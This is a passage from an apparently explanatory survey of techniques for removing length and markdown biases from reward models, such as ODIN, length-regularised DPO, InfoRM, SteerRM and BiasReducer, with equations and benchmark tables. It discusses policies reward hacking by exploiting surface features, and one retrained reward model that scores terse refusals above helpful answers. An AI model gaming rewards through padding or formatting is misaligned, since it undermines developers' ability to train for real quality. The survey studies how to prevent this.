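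A scoring program can also mark a correct response wrong because it can't find the answer. Before reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues had used DPO on pairs in which the preferred answer was always the longer one. Their benchmark questions required a single letter, which was read from the start of the response. The share of responses consisting only of a letter fell from 99 per cent to 70 per cent after the model was trained on example answers, and to 10 per cent after DPO. On questions about Hong Kong law, the larger model's score fell from 89.3 to 77.4, and 29 of its 84 responses did not begin with an option letter. The researchers attribute the drop to this change in format and conclude that their benchmark scores underestimate the model by an unknown amount.

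## Training reward models to separate format from content

Fact checks and programs can score content only where there is something to check. For other requests, developers still rely on a learned reward model, and several groups have changed how they train it. *ODIN* gives length a separate term so that the rest of the reward score doesn't have to account for it, roughly as style control does for a leaderboard.

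### ODIN's two heads

An ordinary reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a long list of numbers, called features, and its last layer combines these into one score. ODIN gives that layer a second output. Both outputs, or heads, use the same features but weight them differently. One produces a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. The method has four steps:

1. Fit the labellers' choices with the sum of the two scores, using the usual ranking loss: −log σ( [r_Q(y⁺) + r_L(y⁺)] − [r_Q(y⁻) + r_L(y⁻)] ). This alone doesn't separate anything, because moving points from one head to the other leaves the sum unchanged.
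2. Add a correlation loss, |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length), where ρ is the Pearson correlation across a batch of answers. It reaches its minimum of −1 when the length head tracks length perfectly and the quality head has no linear relation to it.
3. Add an orthogonality loss, |W_Q · W_L|, the absolute dot product of the two heads' weights. It is zero when the weight vectors are perpendicular, which discourages the heads from using the same combination of features. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both added losses, so the developers normalise the weights to rule this out.
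4. Drop the length head and train the policy on r_Q alone.

ODIN's developers trained the model on about 22,000 pairs from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The rank correlation between score and length (Kendall's τ) was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for ODIN's quality head. Accuracy on test pairs fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent.

The effect on individual choices was smaller. ODIN was less accurate than the ordinary model when the preferred answer was the longer one (82.4 per cent, compared with 86.8) and more accurate when it was the shorter one (45.4 per cent, compared with 39.3). Since the preferred answer was longer in 66 per cent of the test pairs, these figures imply that ODIN still picked the longer answer about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the ordinary model.

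A near-zero correlation is compatible with this because ODIN's correlation loss is computed separately for the preferred and rejected answers in a batch, so it mostly compares answers to different prompts. A model can reduce the loss by lowering all its scores on prompts that call for long answers, without changing which answer in any pair scores higher.

### Scores at equal length

The developers also tested ODIN by training policies. Their judge, GPT-4, has its own preference for length, so they compared policies whose answers were about equally long. They started from Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama 2, trained many policies with different settings, and had GPT-4 compare each policy's answers to 300 open-ended prompts with Vicuna's. A policy's score was

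50 + 100 · (wins − losses) / comparisons

so 120 wins, 60 losses and 120 ties give a score of 70. For each method, the developers plotted score against average length and looked at the best score achieved at each length.

They tried the usual remedies with the ordinary reward model first:

- A stronger KL penalty kept answers from growing, but the score fell because the policy stayed close to Vicuna. Combined with reward clipping, the penalty made little difference.
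- Reward clipping caps the reward, so an extreme score earns nothing extra. A suitable cap helped, but a tight one kept the policy from learning from its better answers.
- A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per token. It raised the score at a given length, though by less than ODIN did.
- A tighter limit on each PPO update added about 2.5 points, but only the runs without clipping showed a clear trend.

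When responses averaged 210 tokens or more, ODIN's best scores were higher than the ordinary reward model's, both with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. The ordinary reward model's best scores came from a larger search, which included runs with clipping and length penalties. More runs also give more chances of a lucky high score, so the comparison was probably a little unfair to ODIN.

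Eight college students then compared ODIN's policies with policies trained on the ordinary reward model with a length penalty. They preferred ODIN's at each of three matched lengths, by a margin that grew with length. In one published example, the prompt is a request to prove that 3 + 5 = 9. ODIN's policy replies in 18 tokens that the sum is 8. The policy with the length penalty makes the same correction but uses 69 tokens, because it adds a reminder that this is a basic fact and an offer of further help.

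A length penalty may do worse because its coefficient is fixed, while the relation between reward and length changes as the policy changes. The penalty also removes only a linear effect. ODIN's loss also targets only linear correlation, although the rank correlation disappeared too.

These results are good evidence that ODIN improved the trade-off between score and length. They are weaker evidence about format in general, because policies with equally long answers can still differ in how much they use bold type and lists, which also raise GPT-4's scores.

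### When length deserves credit

Zero correlation with length is a questionable target if better answers are often longer. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that length is part of quality when, for instance, the user has asked for a certain length. They add that removing a linear relation between two quantities doesn't make them independent. Suppose a quality head gives 0 points to answers of 100 and 300 words and 1 point to answers of 200 words. If the three lengths are equally common, the correlation between score and length is zero, but training still rewards the policy for writing 200 words.

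*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* argues that the preferred length depends on the request, and that earlier length corrections made reward models less accurate by ignoring this. It proposes a reward model that adapts the influence of length to the prompt. *One Bias After Another* likewise cites evidence that methods for separating out length often overcorrect and lead to poor results downstream. It aims only to stop wordiness from making a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one, not to make the model neutral towards length. A long answer can therefore still earn a higher reward when its length is useful, but this approach requires answers whose correctness is known.

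### Extending the method to bold type and lists

Zhang and colleagues applied the two-head design to bold type and lists. They measured format by counting the bold words and list items in each answer. They then trained the format head r_D to correlate with that count and the content head r_A to be uncorrelated with it.

Rare features make the correlation unstable. In UltraFeedback, which supplied the training pairs, very few answers contain bold type. A batch without any has no correlation to calculate, because every count is zero. If only one of n answers contains bold, the correlation is

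ρ = z / √(n − 1)

where z is that answer's distance from the average score, in standard deviations. Reducing |ρ| then means pulling this one answer towards the average. If it is an excellent answer that happens to use bold, the loss lowers its score for being excellent.

Zhang and colleagues reordered the data to group pairs that had a feature such as bold type, and skipped the correlation loss in batches without it. A batch with many bold answers, some good and some bad, gives a better estimate of how much bold type itself adds to the score.

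The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version in paired edits. The last four columns give accuracy on RewardBench after the researchers removed pairs in which only one answer used bold or a list. All figures are percentages, and the correlation loss has a weight of 0.2.

| Correction | Bold preferred | List preferred | Reasoning | Safety | Chat | Chat-Hard |
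|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0 | 92.5 | 85.1 | 83.1 | 98.3 | 71.4 |
| Bold, ordinary batches | 53.5 | – | 77.6 | 70.7 | 81.5 | 60.9 |
| Bold, reordered | 52.5 | – | 87.3 | 83.0 | 97.5 | 71.1 |
| List, ordinary batches | – | 55.0 | 84.8 | 76.3 | 92.7 | 67.9 |
| List, reordered | – | 54.0 | 88.6 | 83.0 | 97.5 | 71.3 |
| Both, reordered | 50.5 | 53.0 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 97.2 | 72.8 |
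| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0 | 52.5 | 81.4 | 75.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 |

Without reordering, correcting for bold reduced accuracy by up to 17 points. Correcting for lists reduced it less, as expected, since lists are much more common. With reordering, correcting for both features brought the preferences close to 50 per cent and kept accuracy within about a point of the original, except in reasoning, where it rose by 4.6 points.

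In this run, deleting every pair that contained a formatted answer removed the bias just as well, which somewhat undercuts the researchers' argument that filtering leaves a bias behind. But it also discarded 57 per cent of the data, and accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points.

A 50 per cent preference rate is an average, so a model could still reward bold in some answers and penalise it in others. Zhang and colleagues tested the corrected reward model on existing answers rather than by training a policy against it, so it is less clear than with ODIN how well it would work under optimisation.

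The paper says that "for debiasing evaluation" the researchers used only r_D, the head trained to follow the format count. This is probably a slip for r_A, because the method is meant to discard r_D. The results also hardly fit r_D, since a score that follows the number of bold words should be higher for the bold version nearly every time, not half the time.

### A ranking from the corrected model

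Zhang and colleagues also ranked eight chat models by their answers to AlpacaEval prompts, once with the standard reward model and once with the corrected one.

| Model | Standard rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 2 |
| OpenPipe MoA (built on GPT-4 Turbo) | 7 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B WPO (a further-trained version) | 4 | 6 |
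| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 8 | 7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 8 |

All four Llama models fell in the ranking, and all four closed models or systems rose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus had also gained places under Arena's style control, so the direction of these changes is plausible. The exact places are less reliable because the ranking uses Elo ratings, which depend on the order of the comparisons, and includes no human votes.

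The corrected ranking still puts the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 WPO ahead of the GPT-4 Turbo preview. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a reward model built on Llama gives higher scores to answers from other Llama models, a bias that neither head was designed to remove.

### Length regularisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to which one could add a head. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the length term into the training objective instead. They subtract α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. The ideal policy becomes

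π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β) / Z(x)

and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + α|y| + β log Z(x)

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula cancels Z(x), which is the same for both answers, and leaves the loss

−log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)) + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) )

Like ODIN's length head, the last term accounts for part of the labellers' choice during training and is not used when the finished policy writes answers. The developer sets α by hand, whereas ODIN learns how much of the score to assign to length.

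The extra term changes the weight of each pair in training. At the start, the policy equals π₀, so both logarithms are zero and ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. With the term added and α = 0.01, a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens longer gets a weight of 0.27, and one whose preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter gets 0.73. The policy therefore learns more from pairs where labellers chose the shorter answer.

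Park and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Preferred answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones (on average, 80 tokens against 76 in the dialogues and 38 against 35 in the summaries), but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long. The regularised policies' answers stayed much closer in length to the starting model's.

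A strong KL penalty also limited length, but it held back other improvements. Regularised runs with a weak KL penalty produced outputs of the same length as ordinary runs with a strong one, and GPT-4 gave them win rates nearly 20 per cent higher on dialogues and about 15 per cent higher on summaries. The regularised policies had also moved further from the starting model, so they had evidently learned something other than length. At the same KL setting, the regularised outputs were shorter and the differences in win rate were not statistically significant, which is still encouraging because GPT-4 tends to favour longer outputs.

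On dialogues, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked at that point. The regularised run improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate, with answers almost half as long.

The regularisation did not fully remove the preference for longer answers. When Park and colleagues measured the policies' implied reward on the policies' own answers, length explained between 30 and 46 per cent of the variation, including for the regularised policies.

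In later experiments, the method's results depended heavily on α and the set-up. Ferrara and colleagues found that it undid 77 to 89 per cent of the lengthening caused by ordinary DPO on MultiPref, but left the policy with a slight preference for the shorter answer. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), the same method shortened the answers from iterative DPO by less than 6 per cent. Ferrara and colleagues' own method learns the size of the length bonus during training. The learned values were between 0.69 and 0.81, below the 0.99 estimated from the labels alone, because that estimate counts every win for the longer answer as bias.

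### Comparing prompts instead of answers

Cai and colleagues found evidence that the prompt can have little effect on how reward models rank answers. They trained six reward models on OpenAssistant, then replaced each test prompt with "empty prompt" or with an unrelated prompt. Accuracy barely changed. For the model based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it was 57.9 per cent with the right prompt, 58.2 with the empty one and 56.3 with an unrelated one. Always choosing the longer answer would have done about as well, since the preferred answer was longer in 59.8 per cent of the test pairs.

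Their remedy, the response-conditioned Bradley–Terry model, keeps the answer fixed and compares two prompts:

P(x₁ fits y better than x₂) = σ(r(x₁, y) − r(x₂, y))

Suppose a labeller preferred a 120-word explanation of photosynthesis to a 60-word one. The method adds to the prompt a length limit that the longer answer breaks, such as "in at most 80 words", and trains the reward model to score that answer lower than under the original prompt. For the shorter answer, it adds a limit that the answer meets and trains the model to score it higher instead. The original pairs stay in the training data. Each new comparison uses the same answer with two prompts, so the answer's length can matter only in relation to the request.

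Using both kinds of comparison prevents a new shortcut. If the added limits were always broken, the model could learn to lower the score whenever a prompt contains a limit, without checking the answer.

To test the method, Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once to make the preferred answer longer and once to make it shorter. They report that their reward model beat ODIN on this quality test across model families and sizes. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Papernotes' summary of the paper gives accuracies of 55.6 per cent for an ordinary reward model, 60.9 for ODIN and 72.4 for the new method. Leaving out either kind of added comparison reduced the new method's accuracy to below 60 per cent.

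ODIN's modest gain here fits the earlier calculation that it still chose the longer of two answers most of the time. The new method's large gain is harder to explain, because learning to obey length limits doesn't obviously teach a model to disregard length when the prompt contains no limit. Cai and colleagues hypothesize that once a model represents length explicitly, it no longer has to treat length as a sign of quality. The rewritten test answers may also differ in more than length, as rewritten answers often do.

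The approach's advantage over ODIN is that it keeps length where the user has asked for it. It would be easy to extend to bold type, with requests such as "use no bold type", but much harder to apply to a vague quality such as an authoritative tone.

### Adding pairs that vary the feature

The most direct way to address the identification problem is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds the missing combinations of format and content to the training data. This resembles the experiments that planted a format bias, except that the added pairs counteract the bias. The result depends heavily on how the pairs are labelled. The model learns to ignore the feature if each version wins half the time, but learns to penalise it if the plain version always wins.

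Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to create contrasting examples for the five features they had studied, such as list structure and vagueness, and trained existing preference models further on these examples. After this training, the models disagreed with people's choices between two versions 32.5 per cent of the time, down from 39.4 per cent. The gap between how often the models and people chose the version with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same.

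So the overall bias towards these features halved, but nearly a third of individual choices still differed from people's. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since people disagree with one another about such pairs. Matching people's preferences is also a better target than neutrality, because the model still rewards lists to the extent that people like them.

Singhal and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler augmentation, in which good answers to other prompts served as rejected answers. These answers may be long and well formatted but are irrelevant, so the reward model has to use the prompt to identify them. *ODIN* reports that the changes Singhal and colleagues made to the training data either made the reward model less accurate or left a substantial correlation with length.

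### An information bottleneck

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to avoid naming the feature at all. Their reward model, InfoRM, first compresses each prompt and answer into a short list of noisy numbers S, then calculates the score from S alone. Training maximises

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, Y is the labellers' choice, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty's.) The first term rewards information that helps predict the choice, and the second penalises everything else that S retains about the text.

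The researchers cannot calculate either quantity directly for text, so they use a bound. For each number in S, the network outputs a mean and a spread, then draws a random value from the normal distribution they define. The training loss is the usual ranking loss plus a penalty for the distance between this distribution and a standard normal one. A number incurs this penalty if it carries information but not if it is pure noise, so keeping that information lowers the total loss only if it improves the predictions enough.

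GPT-4 compared answers to helpfulness prompts from two Llama 2 7B policies, one trained with InfoRM and the other with an ordinary reward model. It preferred the InfoRM policy's answers in 58.5 per cent of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 13.9 per cent, and judged the rest ties. The InfoRM policy's answers were also substantially shorter, which makes the result more convincing because GPT-4 is biased towards longer answers.

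The ordinary policy in that comparison had no KL penalty, though, which makes it easy to beat where reward hacking is severe. On harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, InfoRM beat the ordinary policy by 69.7 to 5.9 per cent, but lost by 29.7 to 37.8 per cent when the ordinary policy had a KL penalty. Miao and colleagues found some remaining reward hacking on these prompts late in training, so they added a second term that penalizes the policy when S is far from the values typical of the starting model's answers. InfoRM then narrowly beat the ordinary policy with the KL penalty, by 33.9 to 27.1 per cent by their count.

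The method's weakness is that it uses the labels to determine which information is irrelevant. If labellers tended to choose longer answers, length helps predict their choices, so training gives the bottleneck an incentive to keep it. Length may be especially likely to remain because it can be encoded in a single number. When bold type and correctness always occur together in the data, the bottleneck can't determine which of them led labellers to prefer an answer. Miao and colleagues' results suggest that the method does reduce reliance on length, but the theory doesn't guarantee this.

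The gains on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models favor content over style, were small, between 0.4 and 1.2 points for four base models. But a model that relies less on style should improve on the hard comparisons and get worse on the easy ones, so the average gain is a poor measure of how much its reliance on style changed.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also uses information theory, but returns to specifying the bias and explicitly suppressing it. Its method had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval among the methods it compared, including InfoRM, but not the highest uncorrected win rate.

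### What the designer has to supply

All of these methods except InfoRM need someone to identify the feature in advance. ODIN and its extension need a numeric measure of the feature to correlate with the score, and length-regularised DPO needs a penalty function. Park and colleagues list as a limitation that their method may not help against exploitation of features other than length. The response-conditioned model needs a constraint that a program can write and check. Counterfactual augmentation can handle features that are hard to count, such as vagueness, but someone still has to think of the feature and produce pairs that vary it.

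ODIN gives a theoretical reason for this requirement. Earlier work had proved that unsupervised learning cannot separate the factors behind the data without assumptions about the model and the data. ODIN therefore supplies a signal for every part of the reward except one, and the quality head receives whatever is left. Preferences for bold type, a confident tone or answers from the reward model's own family can remain in that head.

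A counting rule can also miss variants of its target feature. Zhang and colleagues' rule counts bold words, so it misses a heading in capital letters, even if labellers like the capitals for the same reason they like bold text. Methods that edit a finished reward model avoid retraining, but they also need a way to find the feature. Because a policy can exploit features the rule misses, a lower correlation with the named feature does not by itself prove that the answers have improved.

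## Removing format signals from finished reward models

Developers can also edit a trained reward model's activations, the numbers it computes while scoring an answer, without changing its parameters. The last layer receives a list of activations, h, and calculates the score as w · h plus a constant, where w is a list of fixed weights. If the activations for long answers differ from those for short ones in roughly the same way each time, length corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Removing the component of h along that direction should make the score depend less on length.

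### A direction for length

*One Bias After Another* finds such directions from paired answers. It averages the activations of answers with the feature (h⁺) and of answers without it (h⁻), subtracts one average from the other, and scales the result to length one:

p = (mean h⁺ − mean h⁻) / ‖mean h⁺ − mean h⁻‖

For each new answer, the method subtracts the part of h that lies along p:

h_null = h − α (p · h) p

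With α = 1, the step removes the entire component along p and is called a null-space projection. To remove several features, the method first makes their directions perpendicular to each other, then subtracts the component along each one.

If the last layer is linear, the projection changes the score by −α (p · h)(w · p). Suppose w · p is 0.3, and p · h is 5 for a long answer and 1 for a short one. The direction then gives the long answer a lead of 1.2 points, which the projection removes when α = 1. It would remove all 1.2 points even if some of them came from useful explanation that also lies along p, so the choice of pairs matters a great deal.

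The researchers built their pairs from the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. For each problem, a small Llama model wrote a correct answer, averaging 171 words, and an incorrect one, averaging 184. It then expanded the correct answer to an average of 477 words. The length direction runs from the concise correct answers to the expanded ones. The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, before and after the projection.

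| Reward model | Concise correct answer (%) | Verbose correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect answers when their lengths were similar. Its 84 per cent accuracy on verbose answers came from length, and the projection reduced it to roughly chance.

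The four newer models had the opposite bias. Expanding a correct answer made them 7 to 25 points less likely to prefer it to a wrong one. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for length, and the researchers think this went too far. The projection removed most of the penalty in three of these models but little of it in Skywork-Llama-8B. A reader might fairly dislike a 477-word solution to a school problem, but not so much as to prefer a wrong answer. (If the expansion introduced mistakes, part of the penalty would be deserved.)

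The test has no verbose wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often a long wrong answer beats a short right one. On RewardBench 2, a broader benchmark, the four newer models still gave longer answers higher scores overall, with rank correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47. These correlations pool answers to different prompts, some of which need long answers, so the models could still be penalising padding. The length projection lowered average accuracy on that benchmark only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

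Best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, so the researchers also measured the correlation between score and length within each prompt. They built new directions from the longest and shortest of 64 answers to each of 293 AlpacaEval prompts and tested them on 512 other prompts. The average size of the correlation fell from 0.10 to 0.04. An earlier method, which estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts it, almost eliminated the correlation pooled across prompts but left the within-prompt correlation at 0.12.

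On GSM8K, the projection raised the accuracy of best-of-64 sampling from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent on average. Nearly all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent. For the newer models, weakening the link between score and length changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points.

### Where one direction was not enough

The method also reduced the penalty for hedging. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" made the five models 23 points less likely, on average, to prefer it to a wrong one. After the projection, each model's average penalty was below 2 points. However, expressed confidence is part of an answer's content, so this correction goes beyond format.

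This method failed to correct the models' tendency to agree with the user. When the prompt included a wrong suggestion, the models accepted it in 24 to 63 per cent of cases, even though they had ranked the right answer first without it. The researchers then removed a direction that separated agreement from disagreement. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, this reduced how often AllenAI-Llama-8B followed a correct suggestion on questions it had previously got wrong from 96 to 28 per cent, but increased how often it followed a wrong suggestion from 76 to 89 per cent. A simple classifier had trouble distinguishing agreement with correct suggestions from agreement with wrong ones in the models' activations, so removing one tended to remove the other.

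The researchers also list sensitivity to model style among the biases that removing one direction can't fix. They measured how typical each answer was of a particular language model, relative to nine others, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.37 between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's rewards and the style of Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence that a projection would fail is weaker for style than for agreement, because in four of the five reward models, removing a single direction left a classifier close to chance at detecting style, much as it did for length.

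### Sparse features

A direction calculated from averages can mix format with other properties. SteerRM, which Sun and colleagues introduced in March 2026, tries to separate them first with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that describes a model's activations using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An encoder turns h into a list of feature strengths f, and a decoder, Dec, rebuilds h from them. Training minimises

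‖h − Dec(f)‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the activations, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. The dictionary in SteerRM has 131,072 features for activations of 4,096 numbers. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as the double asterisks that mark bold type.

The method has three steps:

1. Feed the reward model 500 pairs of answers, one version in markdown and the other with the symbols deleted, and record the average strength of every feature.
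2. Rank the features by how much markdown strengthens them, divided by how much this difference varies between pairs, and keep the top ten.
3. When scoring an answer, set those ten features to zero, rebuild the activations and let the model continue from there.

Sun and colleagues reused autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the Llama 3.1 base model. The autoencoders rebuilt the reward models' activations well only in the first ten layers. This was enough because most of the markdown features were in layers 1 to 3. Rebuilding the activations without removing any features still changed the scores somewhat, so imperfect reconstruction may account for part of the method's effect.

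On RM-Bench, which pairs correct and incorrect answers in plainer and more elaborate styles, SteerRM raised the hard scores of six Llama-based reward models by 3.4 to 10.3 points. The easy scores fell by 5.1 points on average and the normal scores by 1.0.

Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between markdown and plain activations. Overall accuracy fell close to chance in most models, and they conclude that effective debiasing requires sparse features. But they subtracted the same vector from every answer, with or without markdown, whereas a projection subtracts more from answers that have more of the feature. At the last layer, a constant subtraction would lower all scores equally and change no ranking. In earlier layers, it can push a plain answer's activations outside their usual range. The result is weak evidence against projection, which had little effect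 on RewardBench 2 accuracy.

### Editing neurons and reweighting pairs

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, from April 2026, edits individual neurons in a reward model. It finds the neurons whose activation rises or falls most consistently with an answer's length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold type, or words repeated from the prompt. During scoring, it replaces their activations with median values from 500 benchmark examples. This is meant to estimate how two answers would compare if they did not differ in these five features. The method edits 1.7 per cent of the neurons in the reward model GRM and less than 0.1 per cent of those in FsfairX.

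Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, go back to the training data and train the reward model again. They first sample many slightly altered versions of the finished model and record each version's loss on the training pairs and on RM-Bench. If versions that do better on a certain pair also tend to do better on the hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve the hard score. The weight of pair j is

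ρ_j = 1 + α (χ⁺ dμ)_j

Here χ contains each pair's estimated effect on the easy, normal and hard losses, χ⁺ is its pseudo-inverse, and dμ is the desired change in those losses. They set dμ to (2, −1, −2) to raise the loss on easy comparisons and lower it on the rest. About 5 per cent of the 74,508 weights were negative. For those pairs, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

### What happened on the easy split

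Let c be the correct answer's lead in score from its content, and s the bonus for a more elaborate style. In simplified form, the reward model chooses correctly when

easy: c + s > 0
normal: c > 0
hard: c − s > 0

If a correction reduces s to zero, the easy and hard scores both move to the normal score. The easy score should therefore fall when a method removes a preference for elaborate style. If the method overcorrects and turns s into −s, the easy and hard scores swap. The average stays the same, so it can't distinguish a bias from its exact reverse.

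The table gives percentage accuracy before and after several corrections. The last column is the easy score minus the hard score, and a negative value means the model did better when the correct answer had the plainer style.

| Correction and reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteerRM, Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 | 41.6 → 27.4 |
| SteerRM with Skywork's features, URM | 83.9 → 72.7 | 73.7 → 72.6 | 53.7 → 67.9 | 30.2 → 4.8 |
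| SteerRM with Skywork's features, Tulu | 91.9 → 54.2 | 73.8 → 63.4 | 33.9 → 62.3 | 58.0 → −8.1 |
| Constant subtraction, Skywork | 88.9 → 20.8 | 74.9 → 54.0 | 47.3 → 81.5 | 41.6 → −60.7 |
| Neuron medians, FsfairX | 88.4 → 89.0 | 75.7 → 75.7 | 49.8 → 49.0 | 38.6 → 39.9 |
| Length penalty, FsfairX | 88.4 → 82.4 | 75.7 → 77.1 | 49.8 → 59.6 | 38.6 → 22.8 |
| Length regression, FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 49.8 → 80.1 | 38.6 → −20.4 |
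| Patterning, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 45.2 → 17.0 |

Length regression raised FsfairX's hard score by 30 points and left its average at 71.3. But the easy score shows that the method replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a smaller preference for plain ones, so the first two results alone overstate how well it removed the bias.

SteerRM removed about a third of Skywork's gap between easy and hard comparisons. The rest may come partly from length, which RM-Bench also varies and which deleting markdown symbols barely changes. Some of the gap may also be justified, because the benchmark's short versions leave out content. Reusing Skywork's features on other models gave inconsistent results. It nearly closed the gap for URM with little loss, but in Tulu it reversed the bias and lowered the score on normal comparisons by 10 points.

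When style gives a model a 39-point advantage on easy comparisons, an unchanged easy score suggests that the bias is still present, although the neuron method's paper presents the stable score as a success. GRM's gap also narrowed only slightly, from 41.0 to 38.6 points.

The same paper reports that Llama 3's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.8 to 39.5 per cent when DPO used labels from the edited FsfairX. The preferred answer was the longer one in 63.2 per cent of the labels before the edit and 63.4 per cent after it, so a weaker preference for length can hardly explain the improvement.

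A simple penalty of 0.001 points per character did better on RM-Bench than editing FsfairX's neurons. It narrowed the gap by 16 points and raised the average from 71.3 to 73.0. The penalty has the weaknesses of any fixed coefficient, but more complex methods should at least be compared with it.

On Skywork, Patterning narrowed the gap more than SteerRM did, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 1.4 points. Wang and colleagues also tried weights based on length alone, which pushed the hard score above the easy one and lowered the RewardBench 2 score much more. Patterning evidently used more than length, although length was the surface feature most closely related to its weights. Patterning had an advantage in the comparison with SteerRM because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the result.

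The overall scores also combine opposite outcomes on different kinds of prompt. On chat prompts, patterning brought the easy and hard scores together, at 65.5 and 65.9 per cent, without lowering the normal score. On safety prompts that a model ought to answer, the hard score rose from 74.9 to 89.1 per cent, but the easy score fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent, which means the retrained model scored a terse refusal above a detailed, helpful answer almost half the time.

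Wang and colleagues traced much of the 44-point fall in the easy score to 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal. Patterning had cut their average weight to 0.27 and reversed the labels of more than a quarter of them. Restoring all their weights to 1 reduced the fall to 13 points, and the overall gain on hard comparisons remained. The longer answers in those pairs had apparently won for a good reason, part of which the correction had treated as length bias.

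### Editing the last layer

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, change only the weights w of the last layer. They train an encoder, similar to a sparse autoencoder, with one output for each of seven attributes, including length, formatting, emoji use and confidence. For each attribute, they calculate C, the covariance between the activations h and that output. The edited weights are

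w′ = w − λ ((w · C) / (C · C)) C

If p is C scaled to length one and α equals λ, this gives the same scores as the projection in *One Bias After Another*, because removing a direction from the weights has the same effect on the score as removing it from the activations. The product w · C is also the covariance between the score and the attribute, so setting λ to 1 makes that covariance zero on the data used to estimate it, and a larger λ makes it negative.

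BiasReducer chooses λ for each attribute by finding the edit that changes the scores most without lowering validation accuracy by more than a fixed amount. This rule doesn't aim for zero bias. For a new dataset, the method ranks the edits by how strongly each attribute affects the scores and how much the edit changes those scores, then combines the highest-ranked edits. This requires the answers and their scores, but not the preference labels.

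Across five reward models, the combined edits raised the average score from 52.5 to 60.8 per cent on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and from 67.0 to 73.9 per cent on JudgeBiasBench. The average also rose from 32.8 to 50.8 per cent on a new test built from Arena votes, which contains only pairs where the voter preferred a shorter answer with no more markdown than the other. A model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100 per cent on that test. In JudgeBiasBench's formatting pairs, the worse answer also has the extra formatting. The main results don't include scores for RM-Bench's easy comparisons. The gains show that the edits weakened the preference for elaborate answers, but a preference for plainer answers could also produce them.

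Training a policy is a better check. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies with GRPO, each once on the original scores of one of the reward models and once on its edited scores. Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 274 words before training, 331 after training on the original scores and 285 after training on the edited ones. Llama 3.2 3B's averaged 301, 318 and 291. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of Qwen's answers higher with the edited scores (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29) and that of Llama's about the same. A strong preference for short answers would probably have made both policies' answers much shorter than they were at the start, so these runs suggest that the edits to this reward model did not create one.

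## Testing whether a bias was removed or moved

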